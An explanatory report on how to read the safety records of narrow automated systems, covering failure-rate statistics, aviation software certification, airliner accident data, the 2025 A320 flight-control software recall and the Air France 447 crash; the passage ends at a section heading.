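# The safety record of automated systems in stock trading, airliner autopilots, fraud detection and recommendation feeds

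## The four kinds of system and how to read a safety record

Narrow AI is software that makes or carries out decisions within one defined task, such as holding an airliner at a chosen height or judging whether a card payment looks fraudulent. Four uses have run long enough and on a large enough scale to leave a public record: stock trading, airliner autopilots, fraud detection, and the feeds that order posts and videos on social media. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) traces automated trading back to the 1980s, and autopilots are older.

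Some people who argue about AI cite how safe flying has become as a reason to trust machines with lives. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, as a warning to the people who govern AI. Whether either argument works depends on what kind of software was at fault and how many uses succeeded for each one that failed.

### What the software decides

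A trading program decides what to buy or sell, how much, at what price and on which exchange. Some programs pick the trades themselves, while order-routing software splits up an order that a person or another program has already chosen and sends each piece wherever the price is best. The fastest programs act in well under a thousandth of a second, so nobody approves individual orders. People set limits in advance, watch the totals and can switch the program off. Brokers and exchanges also have their own checks.

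An airliner's autopilot moves the control surfaces many times a second to hold the height, heading or route the pilots have selected. With the right equipment on board and on the ground, it can also land the aircraft. It does not choose the destination or decide whether to fly around a storm. Either pilot can disconnect it by pressing a button, and it can disconnect itself when it loses the sensor readings it needs. Airliners also have automatic functions that work while a pilot is flying by hand, including the one behind the 737 MAX crashes.

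Fraud detection systems work at very different speeds. When a customer pays by card, software scores the payment while the customer waits, and the bank approves it, declines it or asks for another proof of identity. A benefits agency may take weeks to compare a claim with wage records, but its finding can harm the claimant far more than a declined card payment harms a shopper. Staff can reverse either decision, but the person affected often has to notice the mistake and complain first.

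Feed ranking orders posts or videos for each user by the predicted chance that the user will click, comment, share or keep watching. The software computes a new order when someone opens the app, and no employee reviews it before the user sees it. Users can scroll past a post, mute its author or, on some platforms, switch to a chronological feed. Only the company can change the formula, and a change can reach every user at once. One bad ranking does almost no harm, so there is no single event, like a crash, to count in a safety record.

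### Fixed programs and learned models

An autopilot is a fixed program, meaning that people wrote its decision rules and the rules don't change as it flies. Most order-routing software is also fixed, as are many of the rules that benefits agencies use to look for fraud, such as one that flags every claimant whose stated income differs from the employer's figure. Card-fraud scoring and feed ranking use learned models, whose decision rules come from data instead of being written by people. To build a fraud model, a developer collects past payments, marks each one as honest or fraudulent, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores separate the two groups. Trading uses both kinds of system, since machine learning reached it in the 2010s, according to Gupta and colleagues.

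The difference matters most to whoever has to vouch for the software. An engineer can trace a fixed program's output to a line of code and check that line against a requirement, but can't do this with a learned model. The *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, states that existing software assurance practices do not consider what the "data-driven learning" in such models would require. Learned models also drift, which means they become less accurate as the world, including fraudsters' behavior, changes after training.

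Models that keep learning in service are harder still to assure. The FAA separates "learned AI", which stays the same once in use, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting and may get worse, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The OECD's *What is AI?* says that a safety assurance given at release may lapse when the system adapts, so the developer would need assurances for every future version under every possible stream of data.

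Lawmakers roughly limit the term "AI" to learned models, with some exceptions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain who falls under the EU's AI Act, count fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as AI and exclude software that runs only on rules written by people. But they also include expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists typed in, and exclude some simple statistical predictors that learn from data. The OECD doesn't draw a sharp boundary and describes a continuum instead.

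Catalogues of AI failures use an even broader definition of AI. *Incident 3* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers help to fill, concerns the 737 MAX's flight control function, MCAS. The entry's notes call it "unclear" whether MCAS used machine learning "instead of sophisticated rules". Boeing's *737 max software updates* describes a control law designed to activate in manual flight when the flaps are up and the nose is at a steep angle to the oncoming air, which makes MCAS a fixed program. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, still calls it AI because it "makes automated decisions based on sensor data", a description that also fits a thermostat.

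There is a decent case for defining narrow AI this broadly, because much of the worry about AI concerns handing a decision to a machine that acts before anyone can check it, and a fixed program can do that too. Dobbe adds that a well-performing component is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. In the 737 MAX case he lists faulty sensors and badly designed automation, but also commercial pressure, concealment and a manufacturer with too much influence over its regulator. None of these depends on whether the software's rules were programmed or learned. The drawback of the broad definition is that somebody can cite the autopilot's record in favour of a learned model that has almost nothing in common with an autopilot. Both count as narrow AI, but a case about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

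### From a count of failures to a rate

Ten failures in a year can be a good or a bad record, depending on exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted. Exposure can be measured in flights, flight hours, trades or decisions, and dividing failures by exposure gives the failure rate. The choice of unit can change the comparison. An aircraft that makes one ten-hour flight logs the same hours as one that makes ten one-hour flights, but the second lands ten times as often. If every landing carries the same risk, the two have the same expected rate of landing accidents per flight, but the second has ten times the rate per hour.

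Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, show how far a count and a rate can diverge. They note that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report harm, how much people use the system, and how often a given use does harm. Their example concerns chatbots, which are not narrow AI, but the same arithmetic applies here. They estimated how many chatbot conversations Americans had in which the user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it.

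| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations on the subject (exposure) | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Bad responses (harm) | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% |

Total harm rose by two thirds while harm per conversation fell by almost half. The inputs are rough because the estimate applies OpenAI's figures for its own users to every chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for that uncertainty, they gave "more use, less harm per use" a weight of only 59%. Even with perfect inputs, someone judging whether the product is improving would want harm per conversation (the bottom row), while someone planning a crisis line would want total harm (the row above it).

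A failure rate also gives every failure the same weight, so a safety record needs some measure of severity. A fraud system can wrongly decline a card or falsely accuse someone of fraud, and the false accusation is the more serious error. In flying and trading, a few very large events cause most of the harm, so several quiet years are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, are far more common than disasters, so they can expose a weakness before anyone dies from it. Aviation has long collected them in databases that *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) presents as a model for AI. Gupta and colleagues suggest an equivalent for trading, in which firms would report each time a program's output came close to a prohibited threshold, whether or not it crossed it.

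A safety record also has to be compared with what people would have done without the system. Tired pilots drift off course, and human fraud investigators also accuse the wrong person. Mengesha and colleagues hold that a full analysis has to use net harm, meaning the harm a system does minus the harm it prevents by replacing something worse. This is usually the weakest part of a safety record because there is seldom a control group. No airline, for example, flies half its fleet without autopilots to provide one. Feeds are easier to compare because a platform can run a field experiment, randomly assigning real users to different versions of the feed. The comparison also has to be fair. An airline's accident rate depends on software, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers together, so it cannot show how the autopilot would do alone.

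For systems that sort cases into harmful and harmless, fraud detection above all, a single failure rate hides too much. Four terms do the work instead:

- A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags as harmful.
- A false negative is a harmful case that the system lets through.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful.
- The base rate is how common harmful cases are among all cases.

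Making a system stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate system can have poor precision.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A record with no failures is the easiest kind to read too much into. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for fellow surgeons, some of whom had begun to claim zero deaths, or even zero complications, from keyhole operations. They recommended a formula now known as the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures and n is greater than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n.

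The derivation takes three lines. Suppose each trial fails with probability p. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 flights without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3/10,000, or one accident in about 3,300 flights. An airline with 100 flights a day would reach that total in 100 days, and the record would not rule out an accident every 33 days or so. To lower the bound to one accident in a million flights, the airline would need three million flights in a row without an accident, which would take 82 years at the same pace.

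The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is pessimistic by design, and that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. If the true rate were one in a million, 10,000 flights would pass without an accident 99 times out of 100. But the clean record alone can't show whether the rate is that low or close to the bound.

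The rule is too generous in another respect, because it assumes that the trials are independent and that the future will resemble them. Ten thousand flights in fair weather show little about how an autopilot handles ice. A software update creates a new program, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Copies of one program share its flaws, so a thousand copies that receive the same unusual input at the same time are closer to one trial than to a thousand. In quiet markets, according to the CFA Institute, algorithmic traders buy when prices fall and sell when they rise, which steadies the market. Once a trend sets in, they often switch to trading with it, faster or harder than everyone else, so a million trades in a quiet market are poor evidence of how they will behave during a trend.

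### Failures that nobody writes down

All of this assumes that somebody recorded the failures. Airliner accidents are generally recorded, and official investigators publish what they find. Coverage is thinner for less serious events. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) notes that reporting of events below the accident threshold is voluntary or weakly enforced.

Incident databases cover trading much less well. Gupta and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, searched regulators' websites for incidents since 2010 and found 20 trading errors that they attribute to AI-driven systems. None of the 20 appeared in the four AI incident databases they checked. They say this is because financial firms report such errors to regulators in confidence, and the reports stay private to protect trade secrets and avoid alarming the market.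 (The paper's later statistics come from 2,999 synthetic records, so they are no guide to real markets.) Incident databases do include famous crashes, though they omit most ordinary malfunctions. The catalogue that lists MCAS also has an entry for the AI Incident Database's *2010 Flash Crash*, and the OECD's *AI-Driven Trading Linked to Market Crashes and Volatility on Wall Street* (2023) covers events as far back as the crash of 1987.

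AI incident databases are built largely from news, so sudden and dramatic harms are the most likely to appear in them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that the AI Incident Database is neither a full nor a representative sample. Its press reports are almost all in English, and one prolific contributor often supplies most of the reports on an incident, stopping when the articles get repetitive or time runs out. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in that database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear. Wrongful fraud flags and the slow effects of a recommendation feed are much closer to that case than to a plane crash, so they may also go unrecorded.

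Companies do little to fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that the companies involved made to the US securities regulator before and after each one. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. Those harms include damage to the supply of reliable information, which covers much of the criticism of recommendation feeds. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

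## Airliner autopilots: certification, accident rates and the A320 recall of 2025

Flying has the fullest public record of the four uses of narrow AI. But nearly all of that record consists of accident counts for whole aircraft, and an airliner has many automatic systems besides its autopilot.

### Autopilots, autothrottles and flight control computers

An autopilot repeatedly measures how far the aircraft is from the selected height or heading and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. If rising air lifts the aircraft forty feet above its selected height, the autopilot lowers the nose slightly and levels off as the error shrinks. An autothrottle controls the engines in a similar way, adding or cutting thrust to hold a chosen speed. Pilots can set the targets by hand or let the flight management computer supply them from a stored route.

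On an older airliner, the pilot's control column moves the control surfaces through cables and hydraulics. On a fly-by-wire airliner such as the Airbus A320, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to flight control computers, which calculate and command the surface movements. These computers also carry out the autopilot's commands and apply flight envelope protection, a set of limits that normally keeps the aircraft from stalling or banking too steeply even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. They keep running when the autopilot is off, and a fault in one of them can push the nose down while the autopilot is working correctly.

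The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). Each has one channel that calculates the command and another that repeats the calculation separately. If the results differ by too much for too long, that ELAC shuts itself out and the other takes over. If both ELACs fail, computers of another type, with different processors and separately written software, can still move the elevators. Other systems rely on voting. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which three channels make the same calculation and a voter accepts the majority result, so the other two channels can outvote a single corrupted one.

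Duplication helps only as long as the computers fail independently. If one computer fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two fail independently in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that affects both at once, such as a bug in shared software, both will fail together about once in 100 million hours, a hundred times as often.

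### The one-in-a-billion limit

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that its systems are safe enough. The regulator is the FAA in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure by its effect. Losing the autopilot in cruise, with a clear warning, is usually minor because the pilots can fly by hand. An autopilot that pushes the nose down just before touchdown in fog could kill everyone on board. One device can therefore have failures in several classes, and a wrong output that nobody notices is often worse than no output.

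| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

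The limit for catastrophic failures comes from some rough arithmetic. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed all systems together one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and shared the allowance equally among them:

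1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the world's large jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. Across that fleet, a type of failure that occurred exactly as often as the limit allows would happen about once in 13 years. A hundred such types would cause nearly eight catastrophes a year, yet Boeing lists only six jets lost in 2025 from all causes, including a cabin fire at the gate and a collision with a helicopter. Real systems must therefore fail less often than the limit allows, or have fewer than 100 such types of failure.

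Engineers show compliance by calculation. They take the failure rates of individual parts, work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic, and add up the probabilities of those combinations. No test program could confirm the result directly, since jets have flown only about two billion hours since 1959. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely.

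### How certification treats software

Engineers can measure how often parts break, but software doesn't wear out. Given the same inputs and stored data, a fixed program produces the same output every time, so a bug appears whenever the right conditions arise. Engineers can't measure the failure rate of a bug that nobody has found. Certification therefore leaves software errors out of the probability calculation and regulates how developers write and check the code.

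The main standard for this is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which Daniels helped to write. A program's design assurance level depends on the severity of the worst failure it could contribute to, and ranges from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). At Level A the developer must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of them. Every requirement must be traceable to code and tests, and every piece of code must be traceable to a requirement.

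The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Level C tests have to run every statement. Level B tests must also take every decision both ways. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*, which means showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. Take a rule that disconnects the autopilot if it is engaged and either of two sensors has failed. Its three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

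| Autopilot engaged | Sensor 1 failed | Sensor 2 failed | Disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in whether the autopilot is engaged, and the bottom two differ only in sensor 2. Comparing the first and third rows shows the effect of sensor 1 alone.

These checks test whether the code meets its stated requirements, but they cannot reveal that a requirement is missing or wrong. Level A also does not guarantee a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because DO-178C does not convert levels into failure rates. The argument for the method is that software developed this way has flown for decades with few serious failures, which is good evidence, although there is no control group.

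### Learned models

The code of a learned model cannbe traced back to a complete set of written requirements. The developer of a camera system that finds runways, for example, cannot describe what a runway looks like in every kind of light, so example images replace much of the written requirement.

The coverage tests are also much less informative for neural networks. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so testing it with a handful of pictures can run every statement in the program while leaving almost all of its behavior untested. Duplication also helps less, because two models trained on the same pictures may make the same mistakes.

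EASA's answer is a process it calls learning assurance, set out in guidance in 2024. The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training data represent those conditions, and tests the model on data not used in training. EASA still expected difficulty in approving learned models at Levels A and B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. In November 2025 it published its first formal proposal for AI rules, which covers software that assists people or works alongside them. The proposal sets general requirements, and those for particular fields of aviation are to follow. The EU's AI Act does not govern aircraft directly, but lawmakers must take its high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules.

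To address the same gap, two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a development standard for aviation products that contain machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Until such rules take effect, manufacturers have to agree terms with the regulator for each product. The airliner safety record so far therefore covers fixed programs.

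### Accident rates and what explains them

IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. It recorded one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Boeing, which counts only large jets, found that the fatal accident rate fell by 60% and the overall accident rate by 35% between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025.

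Accident totals for a single year depend heavily on the source. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) includes small airliners, even piston-engined ones, and lists almost three times as many accidents as Boeing does.

| Count for 2025 | Aircraft included | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Jets above 27 tonnes, except Russian- and Chinese-built | 36 | 3 | 67 |
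| IATA | Jets and turboprops of at least 5.7 tonnes | 51 | 8 | 394 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | Airliners for more than 14 passengers | 101 | 12 | 420 |

Most of the gap in deaths comes from the crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board in June 2025. Boeing left it out because investigators had not yet determined its cause. IATA treats damage above $1 million as an accident and has not adjusted the threshold for inflation since 2005, so it now counts milder events than it used to, which can hide improvements in safety.

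Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* provides the best available comparison for judging how much of the improvement is due to automation. It sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology.

| Generation | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights, ten-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and early automatic flight systems | 2.45 (about 1981) |
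| 2, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 (about 2008) |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 (2025) |

The older figures are hard to compare with recent ones because engines became more reliable between 1981 and 2025, air traffic controllers got better equipment, and airlines taught crews to question a captain's mistakes. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. Generation 3 and 4 aircraft can be compared within the same decade, but they fly for different operators and do different work. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved generation 3 aircraft. One involved a regional jet that collided with an army helicopter, and the others involved cargo aircraft more than thirty years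 old. An engine came off one of the cargo aircraft on takeoff, which flight envelope protection would not have prevented.

Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. Airbus classes the 737 MAX as generation 3, so the two MAX crashes are included in the older generation's accident figures. Moving them to generation 4 would narrow the gap but not close it, because the rate of 0.14 implies roughly twenty fatal accidents over the decade.

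The breakdown by type of accident is harder to attribute to other causes. Loss-of-control accidents, which flight envelope protection is designed to prevent, were 91% rarer in generation 4 than in generation 3. Collisions with terrain by aircraft under control fell by 87% from generation 2 to generation 3, which introduced terrain warnings. General improvements in training or engines would not obviously produce the largest falls in the accidents that each device targets. Automation therefore seems to deserve some of the credit, but more for warnings and protections than for the autopilot, which all four generations have.

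Accident rates still depend heavily on people and institutions. IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. Part of that difference comes from the type of aircraft, as turboprops had about four times the accident rate of jets, but the two groups of airlines also differ in oversight, maintenance and training.

Accident lists rarely mention autopilots. Of the 36 accidents on Boeing's list, ten are tail strikes on landing, and only one description refers to an autopilot. In that accident, a United Airlines 787 strayed from its altitude after the autopilot disconnected, and one person was seriously injured. The list omits the year's most consequential software fault because it caused only minor injuries.

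### JetBlue flight 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air from Cancún to Newark. The dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French accident investigators. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the text of the US investigation, as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial archive.

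The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, so investigators suspected the flight control computers. They examined the ELACs at the manufacturer, Thales, and Airbus tested the possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers. According to *Single Event Upset*, an account by SIDC, Belgium's solar research centre, this work ruled out everything except a *single event upset*. This happens when a high-energy particle hits a chip and flips a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse.

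On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". However, SIDC points out that no burst of solar particles was under way on 30 October, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system a more likely cause.

Daniels suspects that bit flips happen quite often at cruising altitude. Engineers already design for them with error-correcting memory and duplicate computers. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels's team also stored three copies of every critical value, so that the software could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

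It is unclear why a familiar hazard got through on this aircraft. EASA refers to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". The update, L104, replaced version L103+. According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, it was meant to protect against loss of control in flight. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channel did not cross-check and that lacked safeguards such as triple copies. According to the BEA notice, the dive probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other. None of this is a finding; the US investigation was still open in May 2026, and its published text describes ELAC software design as a "possible contributing factor".

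EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives on 28 November, 29 days after the dive, without waiting for a finding. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure, which would be a catastrophic failure. By Boeing's figures, an average jet flies about 2,550 hours a year, so 6,000 jets fly about 15 million hours, and a failure at the one-in-a-billion limit should occur in such a fleet once in 65 years. The JetBlue dive was far milder than EASA's worst case, so it doesn't prove that L104 broke the limit. But Daniels was surprised that an upset came so soon after the software's release, and that timing is a reason to doubt that anyone had understood the risk.

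Airlines had to remove L104 before an aircraft's next flight, though the aircraft could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The recall affected about 6,000 jets, more than half the A320 family in service, according to industry sources cited in The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*. About two thirds needed only a return to the older software, while hundreds might need new hardware. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft needed the work, at three hours of labour and $255 each. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed the work (Airbus, 2025).

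The repair was quick because a proven earlier version existed. Returning to it presumably meant giving up whatever protection L104 had added. On 8 July 2026, EASA replaced the emergency directive with one that still bans L104 but allows later approved versions as well as L103+.

An Airbus had also dived without a command from its pilots in October 2008, when Qantas flight 72, an A330, pitched down over the Indian Ocean and more than 100 people were hurt. One of the aircraft's three air data units had sent out false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control software could filter out a single spike, but a second one about 1.2 seconds later got through, and the computers pushed the nose down to correct a stall that wasn't happening. Australian investigators attributed the dive to a design limitation in the software combined with the faulty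 unit, and Airbus rewrote the algorithm.

SIDC calls the two cases fundamentally different because the trigger in 2025 came from outside the aircraft. Their similarity seems more important for certification. In 2008, and apparently again in 2025, bad data from a hardware fault reached the elevators through a gap in the software's protections that the approval process had not found.

### The 737 MAX guidance fault of 2026

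A year after the JetBlue dive, the FAA looked into another software fault and let the aircraft keep flying. *FAA Finds No Risk with 737 MAX Software* (Brooks, 2026) says Boeing found the fault in August 2026 and reported it to the FAA and the airlines. It affects versions 14 and 14.1 of the 737 MAX's flight management computer software. According to AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX*, the fault is triggered when the crew flies a precision approach, abandons the landing and then changes the preprogrammed flight plan. The aircraft may then exit vertical navigation, the mode that follows the planned altitudes. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported on 26 September that the automated guidance could disengage.

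The FAA delayed certification of the largest version, the MAX 10, while it investigated. On 2 October its review board concluded that the fault was not a safety concern, because pilots "retain full control of the aircraft" and the cockpit indications are clear. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* that Boeing has given airlines procedures to use while it develops a permanent fix.

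The two faults were treated differently because they fall into different severity classes. The A320's computer moved the aircraft without a command, while the 737's computer stops assisting the crew in a way that is obvious to them. The FAA's decision is reasonable given that difference, but it depends on the crew noticing the change and taking over during an aborted landing, when they are close to the ground and already busy. Ryan notes that the fault adds to their workload at a critical moment. The fault also shows that test flying can reveal little about rare sequences of actions. Boeing had finished the MAX 10's planned certification flights in July, after 976 flights and more than 2,060 hours, and found the fault the following month.

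### From a report to a repair

Aviation can correct faults this fast because people report them early, somebody independent investigates, and regulators can compel a repair.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses in confidence. In the United States, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Its staff remove names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person files within ten days. NASA's role matters because few pilots would report their own mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

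In the United States, more serious events are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which neither writes aviation rules nor approves aircraft and so has no decisions of its own to defend. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international air travel, an investigation is meant to prevent accidents, not assign blame. The companies take part but don't run it. The NTSB learned of the JetBlue dive the same day and opened an investigation the next. JetBlue, the pilots' union and the FAA joined as parties, and the French investigators brought in Airbus, Thales and EASA as advisers. The Germans later joined with another equipment maker. Investigators could examine the flight recorders and the suspect computers, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's account of what the software had done.

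Regulators can issue an airworthiness directive before they know the cause of a problem for certain, and an airline cannot legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. The FAA skipped the usual public comment period for the A320 directive because of the danger in waiting. Regulators also know which version of each computer an aircraft configuration uses, so they could identify the affected parts by number.

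IATA found that states had completed only 63% of accident reports for 2019–2023 as the Chicago Convention requires, with regional figures ranging from 81% in the former Soviet states to 19% in Africa. The Flight Safety Foundation found final reports for about 58% of airliner accidents in 2020–2024, but for only 41% of the fatal ones. A prompt investigation also does not guarantee a prompt grounding. The 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after the first of its two MCAS crashes.

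## Air France 447: what happens when an autopilot hands control back

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying with a guidance fault because pilots could take over if the guidance stopped. Such a handover, when control passes between an automated system and a person, can go badly wrong. On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris returned control to two copilots at night over the Atlantic. They stalled the aircraft within about a minute, and all 228 people on board died. Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders, which provide most of the evidence in the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

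### From disconnection to impact

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face forward and sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, each heated to keep out ice. In some high clouds, ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them, usually for a minute or two, and the displayed speed drops. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three readings, but one cloud can block several probes at once.

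The captain left for his rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He had 2,936 flying hours, less than half as many as the copilot beside him.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. The right-hand copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. |
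| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovers. The aircraft has climbed from 35,000 to about 37,000 feet and lost about 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose, and the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
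| About 2:12:17 | The copilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In cruise the A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning. The copilot pulled the nose up to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed. It stalled, and as it fell its wings met the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. The engines and control surfaces responded correctly to the pilots' commands throughout.

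The false readings lasted 29 seconds on the left display and at most 61 seconds on the right. The BEA concluded that such episodes do not endanger a flight if the crew keeps the aircraft's attitude and thrust steady. Even without the autopilot, the A330 practically holds level flight by itself, so the copilot needed to make only moderate inputs, mainly to keep the wings level.

### What worked as designed and what the crew could not interpret

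The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings had become unreliable. For the same reason, the flight control computers switched to *alternate law*, a set of control rules without stall protection. Withdrawing a protection when its sensors disagree is reasonable, since acting on false data had made the Qantas A330 dive eight months earlier. But it left the crew of flight 447 without stall protection when they didn't know how fast they were flying.

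The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message saying so. The warning screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could make a crew fear flying too fast, according to BEA. Later in the flight, the copilot reduced thrust to idle, tried to extend the speedbrakes and said he had the impression of speed. The blocked probes had also made the displayed altitude falsely drop by about 300 feet, which may explain why he first raised the nose. Investigators could not establish why he kept raising it.

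The flight director, a pair of bars on his display that shows a pilot where to steer, may have encouraged him. The bars disappeared when the speed readings disagreed and came back automatically when at least two agreed again, by then in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The autopilot, unlike the bars, stays off until a pilot re-engages it.

The stall warning was even more confusing. It relies on angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to work. To avoid false alarms, the A330 disregards their readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. During the fall the measured speeds dropped below that limit and the warning stopped. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by raising the nose again, which made the warning stop.

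This flaw probably didn't cause the crash. The warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it, and the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the warning began to come and go. But the flaw did make the captain's task harder, since he had missed the start of the emergency and now heard an intermittent warning.

### What certification assumed about pilots

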